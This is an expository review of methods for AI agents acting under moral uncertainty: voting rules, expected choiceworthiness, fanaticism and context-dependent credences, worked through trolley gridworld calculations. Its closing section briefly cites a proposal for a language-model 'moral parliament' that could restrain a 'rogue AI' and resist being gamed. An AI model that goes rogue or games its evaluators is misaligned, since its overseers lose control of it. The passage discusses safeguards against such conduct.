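Pitis proves that a combined reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot avoid this kind of inconsistency for every mix of discount factors. He proposes adding one number per objective to the state so that the agent keeps track of the past. A designer who wants to include theories with different discount factors would need something similar, because the proof of Pareto efficiency does not cover that case.

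### A case that never settles

The proof also assumes that the variances converge. They did in all of Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, but they need not. In their counterexample, the agent has equal credence in two theories and first goes left or right, which scores 0 under both. It then chooses between two options:

| After going | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Better | 0 | 100 |
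| Left | Worse | −4 | 80 |
| Right | Better | 100 | 0 |
| Right | Worse | 80 | −4 |

Both theories favour the same option in each case, so the agent always takes it. At the start, going left is therefore worth 0 under theory 1 and 100 under theory 2, while going right is worth 100 under theory 1 and 0 under theory 2. Each theory's values in the starting state have a variance of 2,500.

Suppose the agent's policy is to go left. It visits the starting state and the left-hand state equally often and never visits the right-hand one. In the left-hand state, theory 1's values are 0 and −4, with a variance of 4, and theory 2's are 100 and 80, with a variance of 100. The average variance over the two visited states is 1,252 for theory 1 and 1,300 for theory 2. Theory 1's votes are therefore slightly larger, about 1.413 compared with 1.387, and the agent switches to going right. The two average variances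 then swap, theory 2's votes become larger, and the agent switches back. It will keep alternating for as long as training continues.

This happens because a theory that wins the first vote leads the agent to a state where more is at stake under that theory. The higher stakes increase the theory's σ and shrink its votes, so it loses the next vote.

Ecoffet and Lehman describe such examples as pathological. With these numbers, the cycle occurs only if the credence in theory 1 is between about 49.5% and 50.5%. But if the worse option scored −100 instead of 80, the agent would still never take it, and the cycle would occur at credences from about 31% to 69%. The problem might therefore be more common than the original example suggests, particularly if the agent often has terrible options it never uses.

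To solve this, Ecoffet and Lehman suggest an algorithm called Variance-PG. It would learn the values and variances in the same way but store the policy in a separate network, which gives each action a probability. "PG" stands for policy gradient, a method that gradually raises the probability of actions that score well. Here, each action's score would be its credence-weighted total of votes. In the counterexample, the agent could settle on going left half the time and right the other half. Both theories would then have a variance of 1,276, and the vote would be tied.

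If the agent started to go left more often, theory 2's variance would rise and the vote would push the agent back towards the right, so the even split is stable. Variance-PG does make the agent randomise again, but at equilibrium only between actions that are tied for the highest total. Unlike random dictator, it would not have a constant small chance of pressing a doomsday button. Ecoffet and Lehman conjecture that the algorithm would always converge if training were perfect, but they have not tested this.

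The closest tested method to variance voting comes from language model training. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a model on several rewards at once, such as the accuracy of an answer and its length. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt. For each reward, the program subtracts the group's mean from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation and multiplies by a weight. It then adds up the results for each answer. In tests on using software tools, mathematics and coding, this worked better than the usual method of adding up the rewards before normalising them.

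The result suggests that policy gradients can work with separately normalised scores, but it does not show that Variance-PG would converge. GDPO normalises each prompt separately, so it is closer to variance voting in a single choice and does not account for whether a reward matters more for one prompt than for another. Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward was much easier to earn than the others, the model often concentrated on it whatever the weights were. In a moral agent, a theory whose demands were easy to satisfy might also have more influence than its credence warranted.

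### Changing the credences without retraining

The program draws new credences for every training episode, so one set of networks learns how to act under any division of credence between the theories, and the designer can later change the credences without retraining the agent. The idea comes from *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015), in which networks take the goal as an input and learn to estimate the value of a state for many different goals. In Variance-SARSA, the variance networks also need the credences as an input, because different credences lead the agent to different states.

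This also makes the agent easier to inspect. Ecoffet and Lehman tested each trained agent at all 90,000 combinations of 300 credences and 300 values of X, and plotted what it did at each. A designer can use such a plot to see how far the credences must change before the agent acts differently.

An agent that takes credences as an input may still ignore them. The standard measures for agents with several objectives do not detect this, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. One such measure, expected utility, takes the best result the agent produced for each set of weights, even if that result came from different weights. They propose using a rank correlation to check whether an agent's score on an objective rises with the weight on that objective. Ecoffet and Lehman's plots let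 readers make much the same check by eye for two theories in a small gridworld. With ten theories nobody could plot every combination of credences, so a numerical test would be more useful.

The networks also cover only the theories the designer included in training. Adding another would require training new networks for it and retraining the others, because every theory's values depend on the compromise policy, which the new theory's votes would change.

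## What each rule does in the trolley gridworlds

Ecoffet and Lehman compare their two voting rules in four gridworlds, small maps on which the agent moves one tile at a time. The trolley moves one tile to the right at every step. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits whoever is there. Otherwise it hits X people on the main track. Some maps add a large man the agent can push in front of the trolley, a guard it must first lie to, or a tile that sets off a catastrophe.

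The networks receive the position of every object, the value of X and the credences. In each training episode, X is a real number drawn uniformly from 1 to 10. As with the guard trolley, each version of an experiment had a single training run. The boundaries on the resulting plot show the credence in utilitarianism at which the agent's choice changes.

Ecoffet and Lehman do not give these boundaries as numbers, and they trained an MEC agent only for a test of scale. All the thresholds below therefore come from a simplified calculation, which treats each episode as a single choice among the possible outcomes, assumes perfect learning and draws X from the same range. The boundaries in the published plots may differ, because the real agent chooses among four moves at each of several steps.

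### Multiplying deontology by ten

The classic trolley problem has one person on the side track. For the scale test, Ecoffet and Lehman added a "boosted" deontology, which has the same preferences as the original in larger units:

| | Divert (hits 1) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Boosted deontology | −10 | 0 |

Let p be the credence in utilitarianism. Diverting is better by X − 1 points under utilitarianism and worse by 1 point under deontology, so an agent following MEC diverts when p(X − 1) > 1 − p. This simplifies to p > 1/X, or 10% when there are ten people on the track. With boosted deontology, the condition is p(X − 1) > 10(1 − p), and the threshold for ten people rises to 10/19, or about 53%. An agent with 30% credence in utilitarianism would therefore save the ten people without the boost and let the trolley hit them with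 it.

The trained agents behaved as predicted. Boosting deontology moved the boundary for MEC a long way but did not change the result under variance voting. It should not affect Nash voting either, since a theory's best votes do not depend on its units.

Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest assuming that a common scale exists but is difficult to find. Researchers could ask experts for choiceworthiness scores directly, or ask what an uncertain agent should do in various cases and infer the scale from the answers. Suppose an expert says that an agent with equal credence in the two theories should divert the trolley to save six people but not to save five. In this problem, that makes breaking the constraint as bad as between four and five extra people being hit. Such answers would provide the conversion required for MEC, though experts who disagree about ethics might well disagree about these cases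 too.

### One trolley and two trolleys

Ecoffet and Lehman use the classic trolley problem to test whether a voting rule responds to the stakes. If only one person is on the main track, utilitarianism is indifferent, so any credence in deontology should stop the agent from diverting the trolley. If very many people are on the main track, a small credence in utilitarianism should be enough to make the agent divert it.

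Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence wins here at every value of X because each episode has only one decision. The boundary is therefore at 50% credence.

For variance voting, the calculation needs each theory's standard deviation. With two options, this is half the gap between their scores. The gap under deontology is always 1, so its σ is 0.5. The gap under utilitarianism is X − 1, which ranges evenly from 0 to 9. The average of its square is 27, so σ is √27/2, or about 2.6. The agent therefore diverts when

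p(X − 1)/2.6 > (1 − p)/0.5

which is the same as p(X − 1) > 5.2(1 − p). For ten people, the threshold is 5.2/14.2, or about 37%.

| People on the track | MEC | MEC, boosted deontology | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 50% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 50% | 57% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% | 50% | 37% |

Ecoffet and Lehman's plot shows that variance voting responds to the stakes, but only because the agent averages the variance over many values of X. If the agent normalised the scores separately for each value, the theory with more credence would always win, as it does under Nash voting.

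The threshold therefore depends on which accidents the agent encounters in training. If every training episode had ten people on the track, the threshold for saving ten would be 50%. If X ranged from 1 to 100, it would be about 86%, because an accident with ten victims would be minor by comparison with the others. Adding larger accidents to the training set, perhaps to make the agent safer, would make it less willing to save ten people, while the MEC threshold would stay at 10%.

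Nash voting does better when an episode contains two classic trolley problems in a row. Each theory's budget must cover both problems, and the agent observes the second value of X only after the first problem ends. If the first problem has two people on the track, the utilitarian network can benefit from saving votes, because the second will have 5.5 people on average. In the trained agent, the boundary for the first problem showed some stakes sensitivity. In the second problem, the theories should again spend their whole remaining budgets, because no further problem follows.

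The boundary for the first problem was ragged, which Ecoffet and Lehman attributed to unstable training. The structure of the game may also be responsible. A theory is guaranteed to win both problems only if it can outvote its rival's entire budget on each, which takes more than two-thirds of the credence. With a smaller majority, it may need to vote unpredictably, as in Jenny's case at 51%. The networks could do this during training, when they drew their votes at random around an average. But Ecoffet and Lehman used only the average vote to make the plots, so the plots cannot show an equilibrium that involves random votes.

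### The double trolley

In the double trolley problem, diverting the trolley becomes a compromise. There are now two people on the side track, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing the large man in front of it. Deontology penalises pushing more heavily than diverting, in line with the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm used as a means as worse than harm caused as a side effect.

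| | Push the man | Divert (hits 2) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is greater than 2, diverting is the second-best option under both theories. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent trained with Nash voting never diverted the trolley. It pushed the man when utilitarianism had more credence and did nothing when deontology had more. The agent trained with variance voting diverted the trolley whenever the credences were fairly similar, and did so over a wider range of credences as X increased.

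Diverting scores X − 2 points more than doing nothing under utilitarianism and 1 point less under deontology. Pushing scores 1 point more than diverting under utilitarianism and 3 points less under deontology. With ten people on the track, an agent following MEC with credence p in utilitarianism therefore diverts if 8p > 1 − p and p < 3(1 − p), which puts p between about 11% and 75%.

Under variance voting, σ is about 2.29 for utilitarianism and 1.70 for deontology, a ratio of 1.34. The conditions become 8p > 1.34(1 − p) and p < 4.03(1 − p), so the agent diverts when p is between about 14% and 80%.

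MEC thus compromises in this problem as readily as variance voting does. Any rule that adds up the two theories' scores with fixed positive weights chooses to divert at some credences if X is greater than 2⅓, and at none if X is smaller. The double trolley shows a weakness of Nash voting, but it gives no reason to prefer variance voting to MEC.

Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that Nash voting fails because each network has too much information about its opponent. To test this, they trained a pair of networks without giving either one information about which theory the other was pursuing. In each episode, the program assigned each network utilitarianism, deontology or an "altered deontology" that scores pushing at −1, diverting at −4 and doing nothing at 0. This altered version is not meant to be a plausible moral theory. When utilitarianism later faced ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes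 chose the compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that tactical voting partly explains why the agent did not choose it in the first experiment.

This conclusion is uncertain. In a single vote with an absolute cost, a theory with a majority wins whoever its opponent is, so not knowing the opponent should not make it compromise. Knowing the opponent could matter in the gridworld, where a theory has to spread its votes over several moves and may need to guess where its opponent will concentrate. But this was one of the experiments with unstable training, so the occasional compromises might be errors.

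The compromise also appeared near the 50% boundary when votes had a quadratic cost. Ecoffet and Lehman attribute this to unstable training as well. But the compromise could be a genuine result, because with three options and a quadratic cost, a theory needs about 54% credence to guarantee that its top-ranked option wins.

### A doomsday option

The last gridworld is the classic trolley problem with an extra tile that harms a large number of people.

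| | Divert (hits 1) | Do nothing (hits X) | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Doomsday is the worst option under both theories, and no agent in the experiment chose it. Adding the option made no difference to Nash voting, but the agent trained with variance voting then did nothing in many situations where it had previously diverted the trolley.

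Adding the doomsday option raises σ from 2.6 to about 140 under utilitarianism and from 0.5 to about 4.5 under deontology. With ten people on the track, the 9-point advantage of diverting under utilitarianism shrinks from 3.5 standard deviations to 0.06. The 1-point disadvantage under deontology shrinks less, from 2 standard deviations to 0.22. At equal credences, the agent therefore switches from diverting to doing nothing. The condition for diverting becomes p(X − 1) > 31(1 − p), which raises the threshold for ten people from 37% to 78%. Under MEC the threshold is still 10%, because the scores for the other two options have not changed.

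Ecoffet and Lehman attribute this to each theory's limited voting power. Both theories now use some of it to oppose doomsday, and utilitarianism uses more, so it has less left for the choice in dispute.

The size and even the direction of the effect depend on a score the designer makes up. *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) extended Ecoffet and Lehman's code and scored doomsday at −100 under deontology instead of −10. With that score, σ for deontology would be about 47, and the agent would divert to save ten people at any credence in utilitarianism above 25%. Adding doomsday would then make the agent more willing to divert than in the classic problem. Both scores are reasonable ways to represent that deontology forbids causing a catastrophe.

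Measuring the variance only over the Pareto frontier would exclude doomsday here, but not if the agent had even slight credence in a third theory that favoured doomsday. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest measuring the variance only over actions that the current policy takes, but leave the idea for later work. It would need some refinement, because an agent that always takes the same action in a given state would have no variance there.

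### The same verdicts side by side

The thresholds for ten people on the track, in terms of credence in utilitarianism, are:

| Rule | Classic: diverts above | With doomsday: diverts above | Double: compromises between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | 10% | 10% | 11% and 75% |
| MEC, deontology × 10 | 53% | 53% | 56% and 97% |
| Nash voting | 50% | 50% | Never |
| Variance voting | 37% | 78% | 14% and 80% |

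In their conference slides, Ecoffet and Lehman score the two voting rules on three tests. Nash voting fails on stakes sensitivity and compromise but is unaffected by the irrelevant alternative. Variance voting passes the first two tests and fails the third. They argue that Arrow's theorem makes such trade-offs unavoidable, and they do not recommend either rule over the other.

That comparison omits MEC, but by the calculation above, MEC passes all three tests with either version of deontology and fails only the scale test. The case for voting in these gridworlds therefore depends entirely on the claim that the two theories have no common unit. The experiments do not test MEC's other main weakness, fanaticism, because none of them includes a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes.

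Variance voting also converts between deontological and utilitarian points at a different rate in each problem. One point of deontological choiceworthiness counts for 5.2 utilitarian points in the classic problem, 1.3 in the double trolley problem and 31 in the doomsday problem. At equal credences, the agent would divert the trolley in the classic problem if there were more than 6.2 people on the track. In the doomsday problem there would have to be more than 32, which is outside the range it trained on. Under MEC, even a badly chosen conversion rate would be the same in all three problems.

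### Single runs, certain outcomes and invented scores

Ecoffet and Lehman present these experiments as demonstrations. They chose the training settings somewhat arbitrarily, did little tuning and selected the plots for the unstable experiments by eye. After the preprint appeared, VentureBeat reported that the two planned to test the algorithms in more complex domains, and their slides a year later still listed tests at scale as future work. There appears to be no published replication that trains each agent several times.

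The most direct successor is Pradhan and colleagues' work, which added a theory of justice and two new scenes, one where the people on the side track are crossing illegally and one where the side track holds an animal. Their version of justice penalises pushing and lying, as deontology does, but also counts harm to humans and to people who are obeying the law. The scores for justice look closer to those for deontology than to those for utilitarianism, but in the illegal crossing scene the agent following justice acted against deontology.

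In the animal scene, Nash voting again did not respond to the number of people at risk, but variance voting did. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that variance voting is better for single decisions and that Nash voting is suitable only for sequences. Their results support the original findings in slightly richer settings, but are not independent evidence because they used the same code. They also do not report repeated training runs, and they have so far tested only a flat grid, with a three-dimensional simulation proposed as a next step.

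*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains a much larger set of test problems, 98 trolley-style gridworlds. One is very similar to the double trolley. In it, the agent can do nothing and let five people die, flip a switch so that three die, or push one person onto the track. Other scenes have up to seven switches, several trolleys, or a choice between the agent's safety and someone else's.

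MoralityGym does not model moral uncertainty. It ranks norms in a strict order and gives each norm enough weight to override everything below it. In one example, avoiding personal harm has a weight of 200 and minimising deaths has a weight of 1. On that scale, flipping the switch scores 0.997, doing nothing scores 0.995 and pushing scores 0.004. The score therefore shows whether an agent pushed someone but barely reflects how many people died, so it would be a poor measure of compromise. But the software records each kind of harm separately, and a researcher could use those records to give each theory its own choiceworthiness function.

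The results also show that training an agent to follow even one settled ranking is hard. In the scene with the push and the switch, with personal harm ranked above total deaths, Rosen and colleagues found that random actions scored 0.467 on average, while PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method for learning under constraints, scored only 0.347. The best agent, whose reward included a penalty for breaking norms, scored 0.931. If a voting agent performed badly in one of these worlds, researchers would need similar comparisons to tell whether the voting rule or the learning algorithm was the cause.

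In all of Ecoffet and Lehman's gridworlds, the agent's choice determines the outcome. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) study a case where the outcome also depends on chance. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and can wait two hours for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 40% chance of surviving each hour, or 16% overall. If he takes her insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, 15% that only he dies, 15% that only she dies and 10% that both die.

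MEC, Nash voting and variance voting would all use each theory's expected scores for these options. If each death loses 10 points, utilitarianism would score taking the insulin at −5 and waiting at −8.4. Kolker and colleagues object to relying on expected scores alone. For each possible outcome, their planner checks whether the agent broke a moral theory's requirements when another action would have been less likely to do so. It then picks the plan with the lowest probability of such an outcome. The planner uses a ranking of theories, with ties allowed, rather than the credences Ecoffet and Lehman use, so it cannot represent an agent that is 60% sure of one theory and 40% sure of another.

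The choiceworthiness scores are another weak point, because Ecoffet and Lehman set them by hand. Learning them from people is also risky. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes an attempt to train a simulated driver to follow utilitarianism using feedback from human raters. The driver made the correct utilitarian choice in only 42.5% of tests. In about half of the scenarios, it sacrificed itself when utilitarianism did not require it to, because the raters responded well to self-sacrifice. Without the human feedback, its accuracy reached 90.3%. If a designer used ratings like these to build the utilitarian voter, utilitarianism's share of the votes would go to a different moral view.

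In *AMULED*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2026) used language models to score actions from five ethical perspectives and ran each experiment 50 times. They compared several ways to combine the scores, including majority voting and simple averaging. They found that a technique from sensor engineering, which merges readings from instruments that may conflict, performed best on most measures.

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the technique measures how far each perspective's scores diverge from the others and reduces the weight of those that conflict, so theories do not get proportional say. This makes sense for thermometers, because a faulty one is likely to disagree with several working ones. But a moral theory that disagrees with four others may still be correct, and an agent with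 40% credence in it would have reason to object if the method reduced its weight for disagreeing.

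## Where the credences come from and whether context should change them

Every rule described so far takes the agent's credences as input. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest two sources for them, the designer's beliefs and a survey of the people with a stake in the system. They also raise the more ambitious idea of an agent that revises its credences from experience, but leave it to later research. Experts are another possible source. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which considers how to assess whether AI systems matter morally, suggests that the choice of theories to include may depend partly on what experts accept and partly on what the public accepts.

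### Truth and popularity

A survey can show what share of people hold a theory, but that share is not the probability that the theory is true. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) explains why the difference matters by comparing two disagreements between friends. When friends disagree about whether a cinema is open, their opinions are evidence about a fact, and anyone who knows it is closed can ignore them. Friends choosing between skiing and snorkelling have no fact to discover and need a fair compromise. It is not obvious which approach suits moral disagreement.

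If credences are probabilities of truth, a survey is useful only as evidence about which moral views are true. Robinson warns that a popular vote might produce a "folk morality" as inaccurate as folk physics, which is a reason to ask experts instead. If credences are shares in a compromise, a philosopher's opinion should count no more than anyone else's. Designers who use their own beliefs could defend them as their best estimate of the truth, but hardly as a fair compromise.

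The wording of the survey can change what the agent does. Suppose every respondent is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in deontology. If respondents state which theory they accept, they all choose utilitarianism, and its credence is 100%. If they state how confident they are in each theory, its credence is 60%. In the double trolley problem with ten people on the main track, an agent using variance voting would push the man if the credence in utilitarianism were 100% and divert the trolley if it were 60%.

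The two meanings of credence also suggest different attitudes to unlikely theories. If 1% of people hold a theory, it seems fair for them to have little influence. But a 1% probability that an act is gravely wrong may be a good reason to avoid it, just as a 1% chance of a fatal accident would be.

### What a survey leaves undecided

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three easily confused tasks. Its example is a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove the famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked child after a napalm attack.

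- Value aggregation combines considerations such as the child's dignity and the photograph's historical importance into one evaluation.
- Uncertainty aggregation averages evaluations over the possible facts and the possible moral views, weighted by their probability.
- Choice aggregation turns several people's rankings of the options into a collective choice.

Because people disagree about ethics, developers often turn to the third, which Baum and Slavkovik also call social aggregation. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral decisions elsewhere. Somebody still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to collect and weigh their views, and which procedure to use. A survey about the photograph could cover the platform's users, the general public or people who have lived through a war, and no survey can settle which group to ask.

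Baum and Slavkovik argue that some decisions should be left to individuals. A person who objects to nudity may want their own phone to block such images, whatever everyone else thinks. The credences for a personal assistant should therefore probably come from its user, while those for a self-driving car should come from a wider group. Baum and Slavkovik do not reject surveys, but want designers to state the moral assumptions behind them and let others challenge those assumptions.

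### Credences that depend on the situation

Surveys also tend to ask about simplified dilemmas in which every outcome is certain. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) argues that the weight a theory deserves depends on the circumstances. Utilitarian evaluation requires reliable predictions, so it deserves less weight when an agent has little computing power or cannot foresee long-term consequences. Rule-based theories deserve less weight in situations the rules were not written for. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park should not stop an ambulance.

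Their main example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It has time to deal with only one of two fires. One is in a room containing scarce insulin, and the other is in a room with an unconscious patient. FROBO predicts that the blockade will continue, in which case the insulin would save more lives. But it has made this forecast quickly on a small computer, and a fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade will probably end soon. A deontological rule to help people in immediate danger favours rescuing the patient and doesn't require a forecast.

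In the model, a contextual feature g(x, t) is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how well theory t can evaluate action x in the circumstances. The agent multiplies its original credence in the theory, c(t), by all the relevant features:

cₓ(t) = α × g₁(x, t) × … × gₘ(x, t) × c(t)

The constant α rescales the results so that the credences for each action add up to one. An alternative is to take the smallest of the features and the original credence instead of multiplying them, so a high number cannot make up for a low one. With either method, the agent can have different credences for different actions in the same decision.

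Suppose FROBO starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. The only feature has a value of 0.1 for the utilitarian evaluation of the left room and 1 for the other evaluations. For the left room, multiplying each credence by its feature value gives 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to 13% and 87%. The alternative method gives 20% and 80%. For the right room, the credences stay at 60% and 40%.

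Szabo and Modgil then apply MEC. The left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under utilitarianism, while under deontology they score 0 and 3. With the alternative method, the left room gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the right room gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient. The original credences lead to the same choice, with totals of 0.6 and 1.2.

### A choice that every theory opposes

In a second version of the example, the theories are act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which tells an agent to follow rules where they exist and calculate consequences where they do not. The two-level theory includes a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but FROBO has to calculate the value of saving the insulin. FROBO's computing power is now so limited that the feature is 0.1 for every evaluation except the one based on the rule.

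| Theory | Score, left room | Score, right room | Credence for left room | Credence for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 | 60% | 13% |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 | 40% | 87% |

The left room gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room gets 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. FROBO goes right, although both theories favour going left. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the agent to rank one option above another if every theory does.

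Szabo and Modgil prove that the problem is general. It can arise when one theory scores the worse option higher than another theory scores the better one, as with the scores of 3 and 1 here. If the agent uses MEC and the context can shift the credences far enough towards the theories that give those two scores, the worse option wins. Both of their methods let the context produce any set of credences above zero.

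Szabo and Modgil interpret the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population is reversed in the whole. In their simplified account of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, each department admits a higher proportion of women than of men. The university as a whole still admits a higher proportion of men, because women are more likely to apply to the most selective departments. In FROBO's case, the theories correspond to departments and the rooms to men and women. The left room's average depends mostly on act utilitarianism, whose scores are low, and the right room's depends mostly on the two-level theory, whose scores are high. They conclude that the violation is not a flaw and that it exposes the limits of methods that ignore context.

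### Is the reversal justified?

*The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) offers a way to test this conclusion. A businessman would buy a property if he knew the Democrat would win an election, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so it seems he should buy it without knowing the result. This reasoning can fail if the purchase would help elect a candidate who would be a disaster for the city. Pearl shows that an action that improves the chance of success in every subgroup must improve it overall, unless the action changes the relative sizes of the subgroups.

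By this test, FROBO makes a mistake, because entering a room cannot change which moral theory is true or how many people hold it. The Berkeley figures are different, because men and women did apply to different departments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* notes that there can be no reversal when the third variable is uncorrelated with the treatment. Here that means using the same credences for both rooms, in which case the left room wins by one point whatever the credences are.

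Szabo and Modgil could reply that a credence in their model measures trust in a particular evaluation, and that the two theories' agreement on the left room is weak evidence because both rely on the same unreliable forecast. This concern is reasonable, but the model does not capture it. The forecast's unreliability reduces both theories' credences for the left room by the same factor, and the rescaling cancels the reduction, so the credences stay at 60% and 40%, as if the forecast were perfect.

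The model also makes the choice depend on where a theory's scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both two-level scores doesn't change the theory's preferences, but the left room then wins by 1 to 0. In the first example, adding 3 to both deontological scores gives the left room 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 and the right room 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. FROBO would then choose the room that utilitarianism favours because it distrusts utilitarianism. A scale with a meaningful zero would rule out these shifts, but it would not prevent the Pareto violation.

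It is better to put doubts about the forecast into the scores. Suppose the left room's scores of 1 and 4 apply only if the blockade continues, and fall to −1 and 2 if it ends. If FROBO gives the blockade a 90% chance of continuing, the expected scores are 0.8 and 3.8, and both theories favour the left room. If the chance is 40%, the scores are −0.2 and 2.8, and both favour the right room. The theories' verdicts change together, so FROBO never has to choose a room that both theories score lower. Baum and Slavkovik's formula for uncertainty aggregation works this way, averaging scores over possible contexts with the same weights for every option.

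Some effects of context, such as a rule's failure to anticipate an ambulance, are harder to treat as doubts about facts. For these, a designer could let the credences vary between decisions, as long as they were the same for all the options within a decision. Szabo and Modgil are right that credences from tidy dilemmas may be a poor guide to messier ones, but the Pareto violation comes from giving each action its own credences.

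Their suggestion for future work avoids this problem. An AI assistant planning a holiday reminds its user, Sally, that she usually prefers good-value hotels. She replies that carbon emissions matter more this time, because she will spend little time in the hotel. The assistant learns how much weight she gives each consideration in this decision, and why.

### Trimming extreme theories

Setting the credences carefully may make little difference under MEC if a theory with tiny credence can dominate the decision. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) treat a theory's credence as its support in society and look for rules that prevent such domination.

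In one version of the FROBO example, one person has collapsed in the right room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left room. Utilitarianism, with 99% credence, assigns −1 to going left and −2 to going right. Deontology, with 1% credence, assigns −10,000 to going left and −1,000 to going right. Under MEC, the totals are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so FROBO goes right.

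They propose two alternatives, the trimmed mean and the highest median. The trimmed mean sorts the theories' scores for each option, discards theories with a total credence of up to k from each end, and adds up the remaining scores, weighted by credence. With k at 10%, FROBO ignores deontology and goes left. The highest median picks the option with the highest median score, where the median has no more than half the credence above it and no more than half below it.

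Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, for any set of theories and options, adding some theories with a total credence of at most k can determine the ranking, contrary to the other theories. They prove that MEC is k-fanatical however small k is. The trimmed mean is fanatical only for credences above its trimming level, and the highest median is not fanatical for any credence below 50%.

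The drawback of the highest median and the trimmed mean is that they are less sensitive to stakes. Under the highest median, a theory with more than half the credence always determines the outcome. Szabo and colleagues therefore lean towards a moderate amount of trimming, but this creates a sharp threshold. If deontology had 10% credence in the FROBO example, it would have no effect on the trimmed mean, but at 11% it would determine the outcome. Both rules also assume that all the theories share a common scale with a common zero, so they do not help with the problem of units.

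The trimmed mean can violate the weak Pareto principle too, because it may discard different theories for different options. Suppose k is 10%:

| Theory | Credence | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 10% | 100 | 58 |
| Theory 2 | 30% | 0 | −1 |
| Theory 3 | 60% | 60 | 59 |

Every theory favours X over Y. But X's highest score comes from theory 1, so the rule discards that score and X gets 0.6 × 60 = 36, or 40 if the remaining credences are rescaled. Theory 1's score for Y is in the middle, so the rule keeps it and Y wins with 40.9. Under the highest median rule, Y cannot beat X when every theory favours X.

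### Ranking theories instead of weighing them

Kolker and colleagues built a planner that ranks moral theories instead of giving them credences. It compares plans by hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson in which the decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome. Suppose a company could either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives. If it tries the research and fails, it will have no such regret, because it accepted the risk when it made the decision.

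An outcome is regrettable under a theory if another plan had better prospects from the start and could have led to a better outcome. For each plan, the planner adds up the probabilities of regrettable outcomes under each theory. Kolker and colleagues call this total the plan's non-acceptability, and the planner chooses the plan with the lowest total. It ignores a theory's objection to a plan if that plan is better than the alternative under a higher-ranked theory.

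Hal is a diabetic whose only options are to wait for a delivery of insulin or take his neighbour Carla's. If he waits, he has an 84% chance of dying, which is regrettable under utilitarianism because taking the insulin had better prospects. If he takes it, he breaks an absolute ban on stealing whatever happens. When utilitarianism and the ban have equal rank, the totals are 0.84 for waiting and 1 for stealing, so Hal waits. If utilitarianism ranked higher, breaking the ban would not count, so stealing would score 0 and he would take the insulin.

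The size of the utilitarian numbers doesn't matter here, which prevents one kind of fanaticism. But waiting can never score more than 1, so utilitarianism could at best tie with the ban, even if a thousand lives depended on the theft.

Kolker and colleagues tested a longer version of the problem, in which Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin. When Hal's welfare and Carla's were separate theories of equal rank, the planner chose to take the insulin, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the ban at the same rank raised this to 0.237 but did not change the plan. The increase of 0.128 matches the chance that Hal avoids arrest and survives two steps, 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, so the ban seems to count only if he lives long enough to steal.

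Rank had a much larger effect. When Carla's welfare ranked first, Hal had to stay home, because no benefit to him could justify any risk to her. When his own welfare ranked first, any chance of saving him justified putting her at risk.

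## Language models as delegates

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote each theory's scores by hand. That works for a trolley scene with three outcomes, but not for an agent that must handle any situation its users describe. A language model can read a description in ordinary words and judge it by a given theory's standards, so several models, or several copies of one, could act as delegates in a moral parliament.

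Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika suggested an "automated moral parliament" of this kind in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They thought it would be less likely to overlook something morally important than a system built on a single theory, and harder to game because an action would have to satisfy several delegates. An unsure delegate could ask people for help, and the parliament could restrain a rogue AI faster than a human could. These last two benefits conflict to some extent, because waiting for a person's answer slows the parliament down.

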